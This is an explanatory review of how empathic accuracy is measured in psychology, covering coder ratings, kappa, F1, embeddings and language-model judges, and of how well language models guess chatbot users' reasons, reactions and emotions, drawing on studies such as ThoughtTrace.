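# Scoring language models' guesses about users against the users' own reports

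## How psychologists score one person's guesses about another's thoughts

Empathic accuracy is how closely one person's guesses about what another is thinking or feeling match what the other reports. Psychologists have measured it in roughly its present form since 1990, mostly with strangers and couples. Some now prefer the name thought-feeling accuracy, because a person can guess someone's thoughts well without caring about them. Whoever guesses is called the perceiver, and the person whose thoughts and feelings they guess is called the target. In recent work, the perceiver can be a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and the target is its user.

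Suppose a tenant pastes a letter to her landlord into a chatbot and asks for a politer version, which the model writes. A researcher then asks the model why she wanted the change, and it guesses that she hopes to stay on good terms with the landlord. The researcher asks the tenant the same question, and she writes that she wants her deposit back and doesn't want to give him an excuse to keep it. Both answers explain the politeness by how the landlord might react, but they differ over what the letter is for, and a model acting on its own guess might soften the demand she cares about. Scoring the guess requires choosing what to compare it with, then deciding how much overlap is enough. Psychologists call whatever they score a guess against the criterion. Here the criterion is the tenant's report, meaning her own statement of what she was thinking, feeling or trying to do.

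When a model guesses what a user is thinking, it is doing a small part of user modelling, which means inferring a user's goals, knowledge, preferences or state of mind from what the user does and writes. The accuracy of these guesses matters to users because their messages leave so much out. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected conversations in which people noted their private thoughts while they used a chatbot. One user asked for help preparing for a trip. The message looked like any other travel query, but the user's private note showed that they were an anxious and inexperienced international traveller. The assistant produced a standard checklist. The user privately found it generic and noticed that it ignored the conference that was part of the trip, but in the next message they didn't complain and only asked for a structured breakdown.

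Users often left their dissatisfaction unspoken. In the same conversations, Jin and colleagues found about 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction in the private notes and 450 in the messages. They then trained a small open model on answers rewritten to meet the objections in the notes. After a correction for style, it won 48.1% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of instruction following, compared with 43.6% when the rewrites were guided by the users' messages and 22.5% before any of this training. Part of the advantage over messages may come from the notes supplying more examples, and Arena-Hard doesn't measure whether the original users are better served. The training also used thoughts that people had written down, whereas an assistant in ordinary use has to guess them. The result therefore gives some idea of how much unspoken thoughts could improve an assistant, but the assistant would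 benefit only to the extent that its guesses are accurate.

### Ickes's procedure

Psychologists tried to score this kind of insight before 1990. Therapists in the tradition of Carl Rogers believed that successful therapy depended on empathy, so the idea of ranking applicants to the profession by their empathy was appealing. In 1949 Rosalind Dymond proposed a test in which two people, after a short time together, rated themselves and each other on six traits such as self-confidence. Each also predicted the other's ratings, and scored higher the closer those predictions were to the actual ratings.

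A person can score well on such a test without any insight into the individual, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy* recounts. Two people who both tick the midpoint of every scale will appear to understand each other perfectly. Someone who correctly believes that Harvard graduates tend to be self-confident can do well with a Harvard graduate they have barely met. Lee Cronbach set out objections of this kind in 1955, and they discredited the research for a long time.

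William Ickes, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Arlington, helped revive it by changing what the perceiver has to guess. He asked for the specific thoughts and feelings that pass through someone's mind during a conversation, rather than lasting traits. He also defined the ability by its result alone. Rogers and Dymond had wanted the perceiver to imagine being in the other person's world, but Ickes's definition allows any way of arriving at the guess. A language model can therefore be tested without deciding whether it empathises with anybody.

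Researchers film two people talking, often in a waiting room. The target, whose thoughts are to be guessed, then watches the video alone, stops it at each point where they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was and when it came. Next the perceiver, who does the guessing, watches the same video, which stops at the same points, and writes a guess at each one. Independent coders then rate how similar each guess is to the matching report, usually on a three- or four-point scale.

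In *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, Hall and Schmid Mast (2007) filmed 24 students, each of whom spent eight minutes trying to win a partner over to their own list of the most influential recent films. The more persuasive of each pair won two dollars. The students' reports included "Why am I doing this?", "Stop going so fast", "bored" and "beaten". Hall and Schmid Mast told them to report only what they distinctly remembered experiencing during the conversation, and to leave out anything that first occurred to them while watching the recording. A student who watches herself lose an argument may well have new thoughts about it, which her partner could not have read at the time. Nobody else can check whether she has left those thoughts out.

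Researchers also differ over who chooses the stops. Hinnekens, Vanhee and colleagues (2016), in *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, paused the video every 90 seconds and asked about the ten seconds before the pause. Lewis (2014), in *Searching for the Open Book*, used five fixed stops in a five-minute conversation so that every target would report enough thoughts. When targets choose the stops, they report the thoughts that stood out to them, so the perceiver never has to guess about moments when the target was thinking about little. Fixed stops include those moments too, but a target who remembers no thought may write something anyway.

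### Taking part or watching a tape

In one version of the procedure, the perceiver takes part in the conversation. Hinnekens and colleagues recruited 155 couples, together for twelve years on average, and had each couple discuss a sore point in their relationship for eleven minutes. Afterwards the partners sat apart and watched the recording. At every pause, each of them typed their own thought and feeling and then guessed the other's, so all 310 people served as both target and perceiver. Simpson, Oriña and Ickes (2003), in *When Accuracy Hurts, and When It Helps*, did much the same with married couples who were trying to resolve a problem in their marriage. As they would at home, perceivers in these studies share a history with the target, have a stake in how the argument ends, and are distracted by planning their next reply while they listen. The drawback is that every perceiver has a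 different target, so a wife may score high because she is perceptive or because her husband is easy to read.

The other version removes that ambiguity by showing many strangers the same tape. In *Empathic Accuracy in a Clinically Relevant Setting* (Marangoni et al., 1995), perceivers watched three recordings of clients in a psychotherapy session. The client in each recording had identified 30 thoughts or feelings. Hall and Schmid Mast cut 16 excerpts, averaging about 28 seconds, from their film debates and tested 197 other students on them.

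A standard tape also lets the researcher vary what perceivers have to go on. Some of Hall and Schmid Mast's students got the full video, others only the sound, a transcript or the silent picture. The words contributed most to accuracy, tone of voice came second, and what the students could see came last, though it still helped a little. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to move the procedure to typed chat, where words are all there is. (It is not a guarantee. People talking face to face probably put more of themselves into words than people typing a request to a machine.)

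The choice of version affects what a study finds. Lewis describes a comparison that Ickes, Buysse and colleagues made across several studies in 2000. With standard tapes, perceivers differed from one another more than targets did. In live conversations, perceivers hardly differed, and much more depended on the target. Anyone claiming that one perceiver reads people better than another should therefore say which version the result came from.

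Jin and colleagues' study of chatbot users falls somewhere between the two. They recruited 1,058 people online and asked each to carry out two tasks of their own choosing with one of 20 language models. During the chat, participants noted their reasons for sending messages and their reactions to the replies, and the assistant could not see these notes. Jin and colleagues then gave three leading models the written conversation and asked them to guess the user's reason or reaction at a given point. The guessing model is thus like a stranger watching a standard tape, although an assistant in daily use takes part in the conversation. These users also had less time to forget their thoughts than Ickes's targets, because they wrote them down as they chatted instead of looking back at a recording. But as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, people who know they will have to write down their thoughts may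 think and chat differently.

### Rating feelings from moment to moment

A second procedure uses no written thoughts. Levenson and Ruef (1992), in *Empathy*, showed 31 people fifteen-minute conversations between spouses. The viewers continuously turned a dial to indicate how they thought one spouse was feeling. That spouse had already rated their own feelings in the same way, and accuracy was measured by how closely the two sets of ratings matched.

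In *It Takes Two*, Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2008) filmed 14 people talking about the best and worst events in their lives that they were comfortable describing. The speakers then watched their own videos and moved a slider that ran from 1 (extremely negative) to 9 (extremely positive) to show how they had felt while speaking. Later, 33 perceivers each watched 20 of these clips and used the same slider to rate how the speaker had felt. The researchers averaged the ratings over five-second stretches and correlated each perceiver's series with the speaker's. A correlation of 1 means the two series rise and fall in perfect step, one near 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative one means the perceiver's ratings tended to rise when the speaker's fell. The average was .47, and single pairings of a perceiver and a clip ranged from −.82 to .99.

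This procedure is attractive because no coder has to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, but it records nothing about what the target is thinking. Our tenant might rate herself mildly negative throughout, and a perceiver could match her ratings perfectly without knowing about the deposit. Zaki and colleagues say that their conclusions do not extend to the specific content of thoughts.

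Both procedures are called empathic accuracy, but they do not seem to measure the same thing. Lewis tested 212 students in groups of four. Each student talked for five minutes with each of the other three, then went through the recordings under both procedures, first as target and then as perceiver. Students whose feelings were easy to track did not tend to be those whose thoughts were easy to guess (correlation −.06, 95% confidence interval from −.21 to .05).

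This evidence is weaker than it looks because only three perceivers judged each target. The estimates of how readable each target was are therefore noisy, and Lewis warns that such noise pulls correlations towards zero. The result is also about targets, so it leaves open whether perceivers who are good at one task are good at the other. Still, it gives no support for treating a good score on the slider as a sign of skill at guessing thoughts. Ickes's procedure is the relevant one for an assistant that has to work out why someone wants a letter rewritten.

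### Why the target's report became the criterion

Whichever procedure they use, psychologists get the answer key from the target. They have little choice, because nobody else has the thought.

To learn how outgoing someone is, a personality researcher can ask both that person and people who know them. Lewis did this for several traits, inviting each student to nominate two close friends and a relative. These informants described, among other things, how extraverted the student was and how far the student hid their feelings. Lewis left loneliness and self-esteem off the informants' questionnaire, partly to keep it short and partly because outsiders seemed unlikely to add anything to what the students knew about themselves. Outsiders have even less to add about a passing thought. The tenant's sister has seen years of her bluntness and can describe it, but she can't report what the tenant was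 thinking as she pasted in the letter. If the sister and the tenant disagree about the bluntness, a researcher can ask a third person or watch the tenant for a week, but when a perceiver and a target disagree about a thought, the scoring rule treats the target's report as correct.

That rule creates the criterion problem: researchers treat the report as the truth, although it may be incomplete, mistaken or unstable. The usual wording makes this easy to overlook. In the coding scale that Hinnekens and colleagues used, the report is called the "actual thought or feeling", and Hall and Schmid Mast call it the "correct answer". But the coders are only comparing two pieces of writing. The tenant may have written about her deposit and left out that her first draft had embarrassed her. A model that guessed embarrassment would then get no credit, although its guess was true. People's knowledge of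 their own reasons is also open to doubt, so she may have given a plausible explanation that was not what had moved her. A model that guessed the same explanation would get full marks, although its guess was false. Neither error would be visible in the scores.

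## Turning the match between guess and report into a number

Even after a researcher accepts the user's report as the criterion, someone has to judge how closely each guess matches it. One reader would call the model's guess about the tenant a miss because it leaves out her deposit. Another would give it some credit because staying on good terms with the landlord is one way to avoid giving him an excuse to keep the money.

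### Trained coders

In Ickes's procedure, people make this decision. On the scale that Hinnekens and colleagues used, a guess earns 0 if its content differs from the report, 1 if it is similar but not the same, and 2 if it is essentially the same. The perceiver's score is the percentage of the available points:

accuracy = 100 × points earned / points possible

Hall and Schmid Mast also gave half credit. Two trained coders compared each perceiver's 16 guesses with the targets' reports and scored each guess 0, 1 or 2. One target's report was the single word "BORED!" A guess that this person was probably "kind of interested" scored 0, "Calm, just listening; no emotion" scored 1, and a description of the person as uninterested, bored and uncomfortable scored 2. The coders took nothing off the last guess for adding discomfort, which the target had not reported. The score of 1 is also debatable,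 since a calm listener need not be bored.

The average total was 6.87 points out of 32, or about 21%. A perceiver could score about that much with three or four full matches and nothing else, or with seven guesses that were each only similar to the report, so the percentage isn't the share of thoughts and feelings that perceivers guessed correctly.

The two coders' totals correlated at .86, which is high for a judgement of this kind. Correlations on single items ranged from .65 to .93. But a correlation shows only whether two coders rank the guesses alike. If one coder always gave half a point more than the other, their marks would still correlate perfectly.

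For that reason among others, some researchers prefer to count how often two coders give exactly the same mark. Barone, Hutchings and colleagues (2005) did this in *Increasing Empathic Accuracy Through Practice and Feedback in a Clinical Interviewing Course*, where psychology students guessed the thoughts and feelings of a therapy client. They trained two coders until the pair agreed on 90% of guesses. Midway through the real marking, the coders checked again and found that their agreement on thoughts had dropped below 70%, which the figure from training would not have shown. They revised their rules, got back to 90% and marked everything again.

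Human coders can recognise the same idea in different words, but they are slow. Jin and colleagues' collection of chatbot conversations contains 10,174 private thoughts. Two coders comparing each thought with one guess from each of three models would make about 61,000 judgements in total.

### Fixed labels

A researcher can give the user and the model the same short list of answers to avoid comparing sentences. For example, the user ticks "satisfied" or "dissatisfied" after a reply, the model guesses which, and the researcher checks whether the two answers match.

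The percentage of matches can mislead when one answer is much more common. Suppose that 90 of 100 users are satisfied. A model that guesses "satisfied" every time will be right about 90 of them without having told any two users apart. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the agreement one would get on average by shuffling the guesses among the users. For the model that always guesses "satisfied" it is .90, so kappa is 0. Now take a model that guesses "dissatisfied" for ten users and is right about five of them. It also agrees with 90 users in all, but its expected agreement is only .82, which gives a kappa of .44. (If the answers form a scale, weighted versions of kappa give partial credit for near misses.)

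F1 measures how well the model finds one particular answer. Precision is the share of its "dissatisfied" guesses that are right, recall is the share of dissatisfied users it finds, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The second model has a precision, recall and F1 of .5, while the first finds no dissatisfied users and has an F1 of 0. F1 doesn't count correct guesses that a user is satisfied, which suits a researcher who is mainly looking for dissatisfied users.

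With either statistic, the difficulty of the test depends on the list of options. If the list includes "avoid trouble with the landlord", both the tenant and the model might choose it, and the comparison would then leave out the deposit. If the list instead separates "protect my money" from "avoid a dispute", the same guess could count as a complete miss.

### Text embeddings

Another way to avoid human coding is to let software compare the sentences. A text-embedding model turns a passage into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and tends to give passages with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

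cos(g, r) = (g · r) / (‖g‖ ‖r‖)

In this formula, g is the vector for the guess and r is the vector for the report. The top line multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. If the guess were (3, 4) and the report (4, 3), the cosine would be 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors pointing the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. The lowest possible score is −1, but sentences with opposite meanings rarely score near it. "She wants to stay" and "she doesn't want to stay" usually score high because they share a topic and most of their words.

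Nguyen, Beck and Hölttä-Otto (2023), in *Predicting Empathic Accuracy from User-Designer Interviews*, tested the cosine score from an off-the-shelf embedding model on 449 pairs of guess and report. Three designers interviewed 46 users and then guessed the users' thoughts from the recordings. Three people rated each pair from 0 to 2, and the cosine score correlated at .66 with their average rating. The same method had reached .84 on a standard collection of sentence pairs, so a good result on general text doesn't carry over to people's half-finished notes about what they were thinking.

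Some of the errors came from missing context. One user thought that something would be "quite hard to do in some kind of ai system", and the designer guessed "its technically hard to detect pedestrians". The human raters understood that both were talking about the same system and gave the guess .83, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, while the embedding score was .16. Nguyen and colleagues also found that when user and designer had both written about driving but had different ideas in mind, the raters tended to score the guess 0 and the software to score it higher. This second kind of error is more worrying for tests of language models, because a model can easily produce a bland guess that stays on topic.

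Training on marked pairs may help, though it raised Nguyen and colleagues' correlation only to .68. *Large Language Models for Predicting Empathic Accuracy*, by Fabunmi, Halgamuge and colleagues, found that such training improved the embedding models they tried on more than 400 marked pairs. The paper also warns that choosing a model for its results on general language tasks could lead to errors in judging a designer's empathy.

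### An early test on users' goals

*Reading Users' Minds from What They Say* (Zhu, Chong and colleagues, 2024) used embeddings to compare language models with human designers. In the study, 24 users each wrote a comment about a product they had bought or planned to buy, such as a vacuum cleaner or headphones. They then read a brochure about 13 psychological needs, including autonomy, security and stimulation, and reported their goals at three levels: do-goals (tasks they wanted to get done), motor-goals (concrete steps in using the product) and be-goals (the kind of person or life they aspired to). They also rated from 1 to 5 how strongly their goals were connected to each need.

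Twenty designers studied the same material, read six comments each and tried to infer the users' answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did the same under three kinds of prompt. One asked the questions directly, another had the model first imagine the user's situation, and the third had it produce several answers at each step and vote on them. Zhu and colleagues scored the written goals by the embedding similarity between the guess and the user's own answer. For the needs, they treated each set of 13 ratings as a vector and computed the cosine similarity between the guessed ratings and the user's.

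One user liked a portable charger for its long battery life and small size but complained that it lost its charge when not in use. These are the user's goals in brief, with the scores for one designer and for GPT-4 under two of the prompts:

| Level | The user's report | Designer | GPT-4, direct questions | GPT-4, several answers and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-goal | Charge a phone on the go with something that takes up little space | .789 | .797 | .673 |
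| Motor-goal | Charge it fully before a trip, keep a cable with it, get 48 hours of use | .542 | .580 | .631 |
| Be-goal | Stay connected and feel safe knowing they can contact someone | .571 | .586 | .363 |

The do-goal was the easiest to guess, probably because the comment nearly stated it. Both of GPT-4's answers were about keeping devices charged while out and saving space in the backpack. A human coder might well have given them the same mark, but their scores differ by .12. Some of the difference may come from wording, since the higher-scoring answer shares the phrases "I aim to" and "on the go" with the user's report and the other has neither.

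For the be-goal, GPT-4's answer to the direct question was half right. The model wrote that the user wanted to be connected and reachable, but also organised and efficient, which the user had not reported. The designer mentioned connection too, but along with security, impact, competence, stimulation and autonomy, all needs from the brochure. The cosine was low for the answer that described self-reliance and left out connection. But the designer's answer, which covered nearly everything, scored almost as high as GPT-4's short, half-right guess.

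Across all the comments, GPT-4 matched the designers under every prompt and beat them on some of the goal tasks. GPT-3.5 did well on goals but poorly on needs. The more elaborate prompts didn't improve the guesses overall, and guesses from longer comments were no better. Zhu and colleagues concluded that language models can perform at a human level on this kind of inference.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. With only 24 comments, a test can easily miss a real difference between GPT-4 and the designers. Most participants were students or staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and 45% of the designers had little or no experience of user research. The score for needs is a cosine, which ignores the length of a vector. Zhu and colleagues rescaled the ratings so that 1 became 0 and 5 became 1. If a user rates two needs 3 and the rest 1, a guesser who rates the same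 two needs 5 and the rest 1 gets a perfect score, despite greatly overstating how much those needs matter.

I would worry most about the brochure.

It gave the users categories for describing themselves just before they reported their goals. The owner of the charger may have always valued it for safety, or may have chosen "security" because it was on the list and seemed to fit. The designers had learned the same vocabulary, which makes their guesses look more like the users' reports whether or not they understood the users. Zhu and colleagues raise a different concern, that a guess may be right about something the user isn't aware of.

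The study appeared as a 2024 conference paper, and there seems to be no later journal version or replication with newer models. It is now more useful as an example of the method than as a measure of what current models can do.

### Language models as judges

Researchers now often give a language model the guess, the report and a marking scale, and ask it for a score. Jin and colleagues did this with a scale from 1 to 5. Unlike cosine similarity, a model judge can in principle follow an instruction to ignore differences in wording.

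Some of the best evidence on such judges comes from a related task. *SEFORA* (Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for telling whether a model's comment on a student essay made the same point as the instructor's. Two people scored 120 pairs of comments from 0 to 4, and their scores correlated at .76. The researchers then compared the automatic methods' scores with the average of the two people's scores. Measures of word overlap correlated below .1 and embeddings reached at most about .67, much as in Nguyen and colleagues' interviews. The best model judges reached .81, but a smaller one, GPT-5 nano, reached only .60.

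On these pairs, the best models did about as well as another trained annotator would have. Their scores correlated at .81 with the average of two people's scores, which is less noisy than one person's. If a third person had agreed with each of the first two as well as they agreed with each other, that person's scores would also have correlated at about .81 with the average, so the figure doesn't mean that the models outdid people.

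Agreement between a model judge and people can look better or worse depending on the statistic. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026), a model judge scored answers from 0 to 5 by how well they covered an expert's answer. Its scores correlated at .82 with those of experts, but weighted kappa was .66. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a judge rated how far several answers shared a meaning. It gave the same score as people 66% of the time and came within one point 91% of the time. A judge like that may be good enough for comparing averages over many users, but its score is weak evidence that a model understood one particular user.

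Agreement between two automatic methods is weaker evidence, since both may make the same mistake. How closely they agree also varies with the material. In *From Small to Large* (2026), medical answers that a model judge accepted had an average embedding similarity of .70 to the correct answer, and those it rejected averaged .28. When the task was to reconstruct a question, the averages were closer, at .57 and .43.

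Judges also differ in how harshly they mark. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of documents that were identical except for one altered sentence. All seven deducted the most for a negation, less for a changed name and least for a swap of "and" and "or", but the size of the deductions varied greatly between models. GPT-4o's scores also clustered on certain numbers. In one condition, 78% of its scores on a scale from 0 to 100 were 25, 26, 50, 51, 75 or 76, which are at the boundaries between the bands in its instructions.

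These differences matter for Jin and colleagues' comparison of guessing models. To keep models from favouring their own guesses, they had GPT-5.4 judge Gemini's and Claude's guesses, and had Gemini and Claude judge GPT-5.4's. A gap between GPT-5.4 and the other two could therefore come partly from differences in how strictly the judges scored. The judges also saw only the guess and the report, not the conversation, so they lacked the kind of context that had helped the human raters in the pedestrian example. Jin and colleagues do not describe checking these scores against human coders. They could resolve much of this uncertainty by having people score a sample of the pairs and having the same judges score every model's guesses.

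### Partly right guesses and the level of detail

Even a perfectly consistent coder has trouble when the guess and the report differ in how specific they are. If the tenant reports that she is angry about her deposit, the guess "she is upset" is true, but it would also be true if she were sad. Barone and colleagues tried to prevent such vague guesses by telling perceivers how specific to be. Perceivers were to write that the client was thinking about how much work she had to do that day, not "work", and to use "angry-upset" or "sad-upset" instead of "upset".

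A more detailed guess can be wrong in more ways. Barone and colleagues' students averaged 1.00 out of 2 when guessing feelings and .41 when guessing thoughts. One explanation they offer is that the number of emotions is limited, while people can have any number of thoughts and describe them at many levels. Hall and Schmid Mast found no significant difference in accuracy between thoughts and feelings when perceivers gave a single answer covering both, so the gap may depend partly on what the researcher asks people to write.

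Goals raise the same difficulty, because one goal usually serves another. The tenant wants a politer letter to avoid offending her landlord, so that he'll return the deposit, perhaps so she can pay the next one. A model could correctly name any of these goals and still not match the one she reported. Zhu and colleagues reduced this problem by asking about each level of goal separately. Unless the question specifies a level, a low score may mean only that the user and the model chose different ones.

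One way to score partly right answers is to divide them into separate points. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues did this with essay comments. They paired each of the instructor's points with at most one of the model's, then calculated precision, recall and F1, giving closer matches more weight. Suppose the tenant reports that she wants her deposit back and that she doesn't want to give the landlord an excuse. A model guesses that she wants the deposit, feels unsure of her writing and hopes to renew the lease. One of its three points is right, so precision is .33. It found one of her two points, so recall is .5, and F1 is .4. Adding more wrong guesses would lower precision, whereas Hall and Schmid Mast's coders did not penalize the extra "uncomfortable".

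The penalty is fair only if the report is complete, and the tenant may have left something out. Recall is safer because it measures only how much of what she reported the model found, but a model can raise its recall by guessing more. Dividing an answer into points can also lose the connection between them. "She is being polite to get her deposit back" and "she wants her deposit back, and she is a polite person" contain nearly the same points, but only the first explains why she asked for the change.

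## What language models score, and how people do on such tasks

The most direct evidence on how well language models infer their users' thoughts comes from ThoughtTrace, a collection of chatbot conversations that Jin and colleagues published in May 2026. On a scale from 1 to 5, three leading models averaged 2.93 when they guessed why a user had sent a message and 2.54 when they guessed what the user thought of a reply. Jin and colleagues conclude that users' thoughts are difficult for models to infer. Other researchers have found that models identify people's emotions at least as well as human readers do. Both findings can be true, because Jin and colleagues measured how closely models' guesses matched users' own reports, while the other researchers compared models' accuracy with people's.

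### ThoughtTrace

The participants came from Prolific, a website through which researchers recruit people for studies, and had ten minutes for each of their two tasks. They could use a button below each message they sent to add their reasons for sending it, and another below each reply to add their reactions, with a prompt to say where and why they were satisfied or dissatisfied. They wrote 10,174 thoughts in 2,155 conversations, nearly ten per person. (In an abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, Jin and colleagues give slightly higher counts for the same number of people.) The conversations contain 17,058 messages and replies, so at least two in five have no thought attached, and users in effect chose which moments to report on, as Ickes's targets did when they chose where to stop the recording.

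OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made the guesses. Each model guessed the reason for a message after reading the conversation up to and including that message. It guessed the reaction to a reply after reading the conversation through that reply, plus the user's next message if there was one. It had to write each guess as a single sentence from the user's point of view.

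The judge, another of the three models, compared this sentence with the user's report. It gave a 1 if the two had nothing meaningful in common or contradicted each other, and a 2 if the connection was vague or incidental. It gave a 3 if the sentence captured part of the report but missed its core, a 4 if it captured most of the report, and a 5 if the two had the same meaning.

| Guessing model | Judge | Reasons | Reactions |
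|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Gemini or Claude, chosen at random | 2.83 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | GPT-5.4 | 3.02 | 2.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | 2.94 | 2.40 |
| Average | | 2.93 | 2.54 |

Gemini and Claude scored almost the same on guessing reasons, but Gemini scored almost half a point higher on guessing reactions. GPT-5.4 judged both models, so a stricter judge for one of them can't explain the gap. Unless GPT-5.4 favored Gemini's wording, Gemini was better than Claude at guessing how users reacted to a reply.

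As with the coders' totals, an average near 3 could come from mostly 3s or from an even mix of 1s and 5s. In the second case, the assistant would badly misread half its users.

Jin and colleagues describe several guesses that scored 1. In one conversation, a user asked how to start going to the gym, then gave their height and weight and asked for a workout plan split over three days. The assistant's reply was well over a thousand words long and also covered diet, supplements, cardio and next steps. Privately, the user was annoyed because they had only asked for the workout plan. But their next message asked for a five-day diet of 2,200 calories, without eggs or lactose. Gemini guessed that they were satisfied with the workout and the calorie target and now needed a meal plan.

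Gemini's guess was wrong but reasonable. The user had resented the unrequested nutrition advice but then asked for more, using a calorie figure from the same reply. Many human readers would probably have made the same mistake.

Another score of 1 is harder to defend. A student was trying to fit university, freelance work and free time into the day. After the assistant proposed a schedule, the student added that people at home kept interrupting to ask for favours. Claude guessed that the student wanted advice on handling interruptions to protect their time. The student reported feeling close to a solution, then remembering another huge problem and sharing it to get more personal advice. Someone who mentions an obstacle for that reason presumably wants help with it, which is what Claude guessed. The report added why the student raised the problem at that point. As with the tenant's letter,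 the guess and the report seem to describe one goal at different levels, and a human coder might have given some credit for that. Jin and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how many of the low scores are like this.

The scores for reactions seem low given that about 72% of the reactions were plain approval, according to GPT-5.4, which sorted them into types. A model could have got most users' overall attitude right by always guessing that they were pleased. But the judge compared whole statements, and the instructions told the guessing models to say where and why the user was satisfied or dissatisfied. When a user had written little more than "Perfect", a model following those instructions had to add details the user never mentioned.

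Jin and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rate, again from 1 to 5, how much of each thought the user's own message already conveyed. Messages averaged 3.22 for reasons, higher than the 2.93 that the models' guesses earned. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the first measures how much of the thought the message covers and the second how well two statements match, and a long message can cover more than one sentence can. Still, the models' guesses about reasons seem to have added little to what users had already said. For reactions, the message that followed a reply averaged 2.00 and the guesses 2.54, so the models probably inferred something users had left unsaid.

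Jin and colleagues think the scores are low because several reasons usually fit the same message, and the right one often depends on constraints or stakes that the user never mentions. If so, people would struggle too, but Jin and colleagues did not have people make guesses, so there is no human score to compare with 2.93 and 2.54. They also don't report how the same guesses would score against other users' reports.

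Newer models have come out since, but no one seems to have rerun the test with them. The closest is a check in *PersonaFactor* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that tailors answers to individual users. One part of the system explains why an answer suited a user, and they report that on ThoughtTrace this part recovers most of the users' reasons. This is not necessarily a better result than 2.93, because they used their own guessing method and judging instructions. Their system can also produce several reasons for one exchange, while Jin and colleagues' models had one sentence each and so had fewer chances to match the reason the user reported.

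Su and colleagues also had two graduate students check 200 of the system's explanations on other material. The students accepted 98% as coherent and supported by what the user had written and the answer the user had received. This check measures plausibility, and Claude's guess about the interruptions would surely have passed it.

ThoughtTrace is public, and researchers have begun to train models on it. *MIMESIS* (2026), for example, used the users' reports to train models that imitate users. In future reruns, a model trained on the reports may score well because it has memorized them.

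### Predicting the next message

Low scores would matter less if the reports were arbitrary, since nobody could be expected to guess a remark that had little to do with what the user was doing. Jin and colleagues ran a second experiment relevant to this, in which the same three models predicted each user's next message, once from the conversation alone and once with the user's reports inserted at the right places. A judge scored the predictions from 0 to 100.

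With the reports, the three models' average score rose from 21.6 to 30.6. Claude improved most, from 21.3 to 35.5. GPT-5.4 rose from 21.4 to 27.4, and Gemini from 22.1 to 28.9.

A conversation about Paris shows how a user's report can help models predict the user's next message. The user asked what to do there and received a five-day itinerary of roughly 1,500 words, which ended with an invitation to share travel dates, budget and interests. From the conversation alone, GPT-5.4 and Gemini predicted that the user would supply such details, and Claude predicted that the user would ask how long to stay and when to go. The user privately found the answer overwhelming and thought it should have been narrowed down. Given that reaction, all three models predicted that the user would ask for a short list, and the user did ask for the top three things to do.

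Reports can also mislead models, because people don't act on every thought they report. A user who was learning the piano noted privately that a reply had too many bullet points, but didn't mention formatting in the next message. Gemini read the note and predicted a complaint about formatting, and all three models did worse with the reports than without them.

Even with the reports, the average prediction scored closer to 25 on the judge's scale, which stands for a vague connection, than to 50, which stands for capturing part of the message but not its core. Jin and colleagues also had a model rate the quality of every thought from 1 to 5, and kept only examples rated 4 or 5 for telling the reader something beyond the conversation. An unfiltered set of reports, including perfunctory ones, would presumably help less. Some of the reports that helped also come close to stating the next message,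 as the one about Paris did. The experiment is good evidence that many reports are connected with what users go on to do, but it does not measure how accurate the reports are.

### Comparisons with people

*Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4, Claude and Gemini with 127 students at judging the emotional states of people recorded telling emotional stories from their own lives. The models read transcripts, while the students either read the same transcripts or watched the original videos. The models were at least as accurate as the students, and this held for positive and negative emotions separately. Oded and colleagues suggest that the words alone contain enough information for an accurate judgement, and that people may not make full use of them.

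*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 729 posts from the 123 social media users in the United States who wrote them. For each of their posts, the users selected every emotion they believed it expressed from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six strangers then did the same for each post. Three shared the user's age group, gender and racial group, and three differed from the user on at least two of these. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts.

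Li and colleagues took a majority vote within each group and compared the result with the author's own labels. They calculated precision, recall and F1 for each emotion, then averaged each measure over the emotions (a macro average), so that a rare emotion such as grief counted as much as joy.

| Readers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | .38 | .29 | .32 |
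| People dissimilar to the author | .36 | .24 | .28 |
| Language models | .38 | .50 | .40 |

The models' lead comes from recall. They found many more of the emotions that authors had ticked than the similar readers did, but when they named an emotion, they were right no more often. If authors had ticked an emotion 100 times and it matched these average figures exactly, the models would find 50 of those cases and wrongly see the emotion in about 82 other posts. The similar readers would find 29 and be wrong about 47. Whether that makes the models better depends on what the labels are for. For example, an assistant that apologised each time it detected annoyance would apologise to many people who weren't annoyed.

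Some of the models' lead may also come from the voting. If three readers each see a different emotion in a post, a majority vote yields no label. The models generally agreed with one another more than the people did, so more of their labels won a majority. When Li and colleagues scored readers one at a time, recall averaged .39 for similar readers and .35 for dissimilar ones, which is closer to the models' .50. These averages are over readers, not emotions, so they can't be compared exactly with the table. Similar readers matched or beat the models on grief, sadness and curiosity. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race raised F1 by a statistically significant but negligible amount.

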